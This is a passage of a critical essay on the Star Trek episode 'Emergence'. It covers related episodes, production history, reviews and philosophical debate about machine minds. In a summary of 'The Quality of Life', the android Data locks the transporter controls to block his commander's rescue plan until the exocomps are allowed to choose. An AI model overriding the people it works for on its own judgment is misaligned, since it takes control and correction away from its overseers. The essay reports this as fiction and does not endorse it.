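The crew had handled this kind of question more carefully before. In "The Quality of Life", from season 6, a scientist named Farallon uses exocomps to maintain a mining device. One refuses to enter a tunnel moments before an explosion inside. Data suspects that it was protecting itself, and he tests the idea by sending an exocomp to do a repair and setting off a false danger signal. It keeps working, so the test seems to fail. Data then discovers that the exocomp also fixed the false alarm, and he concludes that it knew it was in no danger.

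Being wrong has much graver consequences once radiation traps Picard and La Forge at the mining station. Riker wants to use the exocomps to save them, which would probably destroy the machines, and Data locks the transporter controls to stop him. Data unlocks them only when Riker agrees to let the exocomps choose. They choose to go, and one sacrifices itself so that the others can get back. Farallon still isn't sure that they are sentient, but she promises to stop mistreating them.

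TrekToday's reviewer calls "Emergence" the logical sequel to that story, though the script draws no connection. The omission is stranger because Data, who risked his captain's life a season earlier for a few repair tools that might be alive, now tries to shut down a mind he identified himself, apparently without asking whether he should.

The season 3 opener, "Evolution", is an even closer parallel to "Emergence", because it too begins with the Enterprise malfunctioning. The cause is nanites, microscopic medical machines that Dr. Crusher's teenage son Wesley accidentally released. According to Memory Alpha, they are eating the computer's memory and multiplying. A visiting astrophysicist, Paul Stubbs, wants to kill them before they ruin his experiment. Dr. Crusher defends them, arguing that they work together and teach each other new skills. Picard says he cannot exterminate something that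 may or may not be intelligent.

Stubbs then kills many of the nanites with gamma radiation, and toxic gas floods the bridge. Data takes the gas as retaliation, and therefore as evidence that they have a collective intelligence. Worf suggests exterminating them, but Picard has Data try to talk to them through the universal translator. After the nanites injure Stubbs with an electric shock, even Picard decides to irradiate them, but Data makes contact just before he does.

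Picard's patience ran out roughly when the nanites started attacking people on purpose. That may be part of why he treated the ship's intelligence more gently, since letting the air run out seems more like carelessness than malice. Data later let the nanites speak through his body, at the risk of giving them control of a senior officer. They said that they had only been looking for raw materials and had meant no harm. The two sides made peace, and the nanites helped rebuild the computer.

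In "Emergence", Troi talks to the passengers about where the train is going, but nobody asks what the life-form will do once it gets there. No one like Stubbs or Farallon argues the other side while the crew can still act, and Data raises the problem only after the life-form has left. The nanites asked for a new home and got the planet Kavis Alpha IV, so Starfleet at least knows where to find them if Picard was wrong about them.

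## What the makers said and how critics and viewers judged it

The writers started with the holodeck, and the thinking ship and the life-form came later. That may be one reason nobody aboard asks where the life-form is going.

The newsletter review *Emergence* quotes Brannon Braga as wanting one more holodeck show, "like we've never seen before". He first thought of bringing back Dixon Hill, the private detective Picard plays on the holodeck. According to TrekCore's *Episode Behind the Scenes*, Braga said the staff had been developing a last Dixon Hill story but dropped it as "too familiar". He then imagined the crew trapped in a mix of Hill's world, King Arthur's court, the Old West and modern New York. From there he "ended up coming up with the concept of the ship developing a psyche".

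The ship's mind began as a way to explain the mixture of holodeck programs, which accounts for some puzzling things in the story. The passengers come from unrelated programs because Braga wanted to mix them. The ship's intelligence never explains itself through the computer's voice, probably because Braga wanted the crew to "interpret the symbolism", and Troi would have no role if the ship could talk. In these quotations he speaks of a psyche and its subconscious, never of emergence or artificial intelligence. Joe Menosky may well have written Data's speech about consciousness, since he wrote the teleplay, but neither page confirms this.

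The idea of a starship becoming a mind can still be good even though someone thought it up to justify a train. But that origin is a reason not to treat every detail on the train as part of a worked-out theory of machine minds.

Braga couldn't write the script because he and Ronald D. Moore were busy with the finale, so Jeri Taylor, one of the producers, phoned Menosky in France. The director, Cliff Bole, joked that Menosky might have "had a couple of mushrooms" when he wrote the first draft. Bole liked the ideas but thought nobody could shoot them even in thirty-five days, far longer than a television episode gets. Naren Shankar then revised the script without credit, mostly by cutting back the fantastical parts. Neither page describes what he cut, so the first draft may have included more about the ship's mind or only stranger passengers.

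Neither page says where the makers' remarks first appeared. Both give Bole's jokes in almost the same words, which suggests a common source, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

### A borrowed train and an empty street

The finale took much of the money, so the production saved where it could. Richard James, the production designer, had planned an Art Deco train carriage, but rising costs threatened the plan. According to TrekCore, a carpenter then mentioned that he had worked on the train car for the film *Bram Stoker's Dracula*. The production rented that car, brought it to the studio on a flatbed trailer and refurbished it in a 1920s style. Bole estimated that building one would have cost another $120,000.

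The same TrekCore page says the episode used "an actual Orient Express parlour car". Both claims could be true if the *Dracula* filmmakers had converted a real carriage, but nobody says they did. The *Dracula* account is more likely to be right because it is more detailed, and Doux Reviews and the newsletter both give a version of it.

The Keystone City scenes were filmed on Paramount's standing New York street. The series had used it for "The Big Goodbye", the first Dixon Hill episode, though Hill himself didn't make it into this story. The shot of the train braking comes from the 1974 film *Murder on the Orient Express*. Bole had to beg for it, because executive producer Rick Berman objected that no character could have seen the wheels. The MacPherson Nebula is footage of laser light bouncing off plastic, which effects supervisor Dan Curry had shot years before.

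The new life-form is computer-animated. The newsletter credits the animation to Steven Spielberg's company Amblin and calls it "utterly unconvincing". Several reviewers compare the life-form to a silly straw. Quinn, at Doux Reviews, had expected it to turn into something.

These limits matter to anyone who reads the holodeck as a picture of the ship's mind. Quinn noticed that Keystone City has no passers-by and feels like a video game with poor immersion. Nothing on screen shows whether the street is empty because a young mind can imagine a street but not the people in it, or because the production didn't want to pay for extras.

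### Prospero's last spell

The episode opens with Data performing the speech in which Prospero promises to give up his "rough magic" and break his staff. Picard then explains the speech. According to *Lynch's Spoiler Review* (Lynch, 1994), Picard describes Prospero's final creative act and places it at the end of the Renaissance, in "a world in which he was no longer needed". A viewer at Jammer's Reviews remembers Picard adding that Shakespeare was excited about the new era.

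The dialogue goes no further than that. Picard is coaching an actor, and neither he nor Data knows that their television series has two more stories to go. But many viewers have heard a farewell in the scene. Lynch did so within days of the broadcast. He pointed out that *The Tempest* was Shakespeare's last play, and he wondered whether Menosky was also saying goodbye. (Menosky wasn't leaving *Star Trek* for good, as he later wrote for *Voyager*. Shakespeare wasn't quite finished either, since he went on to co-write at least two more plays.)

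Others extend the idea to the life-form. One viewer at Jammer's Reviews notes that it comes out of the holodeck, where the crew tell themselves stories, and takes it to mean that the show will live on after its writers and cast stop working on it. A reader at Reactor thinks the new life is the fans. Another viewer thinks it is *Deep Space Nine*, the next *Star Trek* series, partly because the nodes look a bit like that show's space station, though the series had already been on the air for more than a year. *Voyager*, which began in 1995, fits the dates better. Eruditorum Press' *Ghost Train* calls the *Voyager* reading defensible but "unbelievably cynical and limiting".

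It is quite plausible to read the episode as a farewell. The writers chose a play famous for its goodbye, used the speech in which Prospero renounces magic, and returned to the play in the closing scene. The passengers also vanish when their work is done, much as Prospero's spirits do. But none of the makers mentions a farewell in their quoted remarks, and Braga's stated aim was only to do a last holodeck story. One viewer who caught the allusion in 1994 complains that it doesn't carry through the rest of the plot. The more specific readings are weaker because they conflict over whether the baby represents fans, *Deep Space Nine* or *Voyager*.

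The farewell reading makes better sense of Picard's closing speech. If the speech is about the series, then the new thing came out of seven years of stories that people wrote with certain values in mind, and they can reasonably hope those values will last. That explains why a writer might give Picard the line, but it doesn't give Picard a better reason to trust the life-form.

### What the ratings say

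Critics have disagreed about the episode from the start, and the earliest review cited here is the most favorable. Lynch gave it "7 or so", which TrekToday's episode guide records as 7/10. He found it "pretty nicely strange" and the best episode in quite a while. That is limited praise, because *Lynch's Summary Review* (1994), posted that July, called most of the season "the Blah of times". He also wasn't sure how well "Emergence" would age.

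| Who | When | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Lynch | May 1994 | About 7 out of 10 |
| Keith DeCandido, Reactor | March 2013 | 1 out of 10 |
| Jammer's Reviews | Undated | 1.5 out of 4 |
| Samantha Quinn, Doux Reviews | October 2019 | 2.5 out of 4 |
| Users of IMDb, a film and television database | March 2026 | 65%, from 2,473 votes |
| Users of TMDb, a similar database | March 2026 | 63%, from 44 votes |

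Two lists are harsher than most of these scores. In 2014 the staff of the technology site Ars Technica included "Emergence" among their least favorite episodes of the series, calling it "ludicrously terrible". WhatCulture ranks it seventh among the ten worst holodeck episodes but praises Brent Spiner's performance as Prospero, which DeCandido thought a little stilted.

Quinn's 2.5 out of 4 is about 63%, so she and the database users roughly agree that the episode is average, although people who rate single episodes of an old series are mostly fans, and 65% may be a poor mark from a fan. An average also doesn't show whether most voters were indifferent or whether some loved the train and others hated it. Nor do the scores measure the quality of the argument about consciousness, since a viewer could find the idea brilliant and still give a low score because the scenes on the train drag.

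### A good idea that the episode leaves alone

The most common complaint is that the episode wasted a good idea. Jammer's Reviews finds the premise "reasonably intriguing" but the holodeck scenes a muddle with only the illusion of meaning. Quinn calls it the right idea with perhaps the wrong execution. DeCandido argues that the early series would at least have moralized awkwardly about a new life-form, and that the middle years would have found a real ethical dilemma in it, but in "Emergence" hardly anyone makes a fuss.

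Swarts (2011), in *The Final Star Of The Series Gets An Episode At Last*, most clearly raises the question the episode leaves out, which is whether people who build intelligent machines and use them as tools are creating a slave race. Swarts accuses the episode of cowardice for avoiding this question by revealing that the Enterprise isn't responsible for its own evolution. That overstates what the crew learn, since Data only suggests that a storm started the process. But the complaint still holds, because the crew spend the episode trying to get their ship back and nobody asks whether they would be entitled to it if the mind had stayed.

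Boudinot calls the episode "thought-provoking" and jokes that the crew don't have to wonder for long whether the Enterprise is alive, because the series ends two episodes later. The ship's intelligence has already disappeared by the end of "Emergence".

Bennett, in his comment at Reactor, blames the format. He thinks a more serialized show could have spent several episodes on how the crew's relationship with their ship changed. In 1994 the Enterprise had to be an ordinary ship again by the following week. This explanation seems fairer than DeCandido's claim that nobody much cared while making the episode, since Bole cared enough to beg for a few seconds of sparks. More likely, a small budget, a late rewrite and the approaching finale left little room for anything beyond the plot.

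The defenders mostly praise the episode for things other than how it explores its idea. Moore says that "the re-creation of the Orient Express alone is worth the price of admission". Lynch likes that some oddities, such as the knight's paper dolls, go unexplained. A viewer at Jammer's Reviews agrees, and also enjoys seeing the whole crew work on one weird problem together.

*Ghost Train*, an essay from Eruditorum Press, concedes that the series has better-made episodes but says that none "embodies the potential" of the show better. The essay is closer to a prose poem than an argument, and its main point is that a symbol doesn't have to stand for any one thing. On that view, working out which passenger is the navigation system misses the point of the train. This is a good answer to people who dislike the episode for being obscure, but it doesn't address Swarts's complaint about a question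 the crew could have asked in plain English.

A commenter on the essay answered the critics directly in May 2016. The commenter's favorite thing about the episode is that the ship has a baby and everyone is fine with it. Nobody insists on killing the mind to restore normal life, and the baby doesn't come back for revenge. DeCandido criticizes the episode for this same calm. The commenter is right that a fight would have been a lazier story.

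### Scholars and the AI debate

Scholars seem to have written very little about "Emergence", even where it would fit their subject. Norgard's *Artificial Life, Divinity, and Mythology in Star Trek* (2024) surveys the franchise's computers, androids and holograms without discussing the episode. It gives several pages to another ship's computer that becomes a person, Zora from the 2018 short "Calypso", who names herself, falls in love and makes a holographic body. Zora can say what she wants, which gives critics far more to analyze.

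Relke (2006), in *Drones, Clones and Alpha Babes*, has a chapter called "Cyborg Emergence", but the book's index has no entry for the episode. There she compares the Borg, a collective of linked cyborgs, with the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's theory that a mind is a society of small parts, each mindless alone. The theory would suit the Enterprise at least as well, because parts such as the warp engine are mindless on their own, whereas each Borg drone starts out as a person.

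The fullest philosophical response, Koukl's *When the Enterprise Got a Soul* (2013), criticizes the whole idea. Koukl writes as a Christian who believes in an immaterial soul, and he admits that he doesn't really watch *Star Trek*. He argues that wetness emerges from water molecules but is only an effect of them and does nothing to them. If consciousness emerges from matter in the same way, it too causes nothing. Something that causes nothing can't choose anything, he concludes, so it makes no sense to respect the ship's choices.

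The weak step in Koukl's argument is the one about wetness. A wet floor makes people slip through the action of its molecules, and a weakly emergent mind could likewise make choices through the activity of its parts. Koukl has a stronger case against strong emergence. If the circuits already produce everything the ship does, it's hard to see what a consciousness beyond them could add. Philosophers have long debated this without settling it. But even a mind that caused nothing might suffer, and that would be a reason to care what happens to it.

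He also asks why the ship's wishes should outrank the crew's when the two conflict. That's a good question, and the episode avoids it only by having La Forge find a nebula that gives both sides what they need.

There's no good evidence that "Emergence" has influenced the debate about real AI. Researchers call some abilities of language models "emergent", but philosophers and scientists were using the word long before the episode aired in 1994. The closest link is a comment at Doux Reviews in which a reader sets aside "the algorithms that steal other people's work" and wonders whether a true AI would behave as the Enterprise does.
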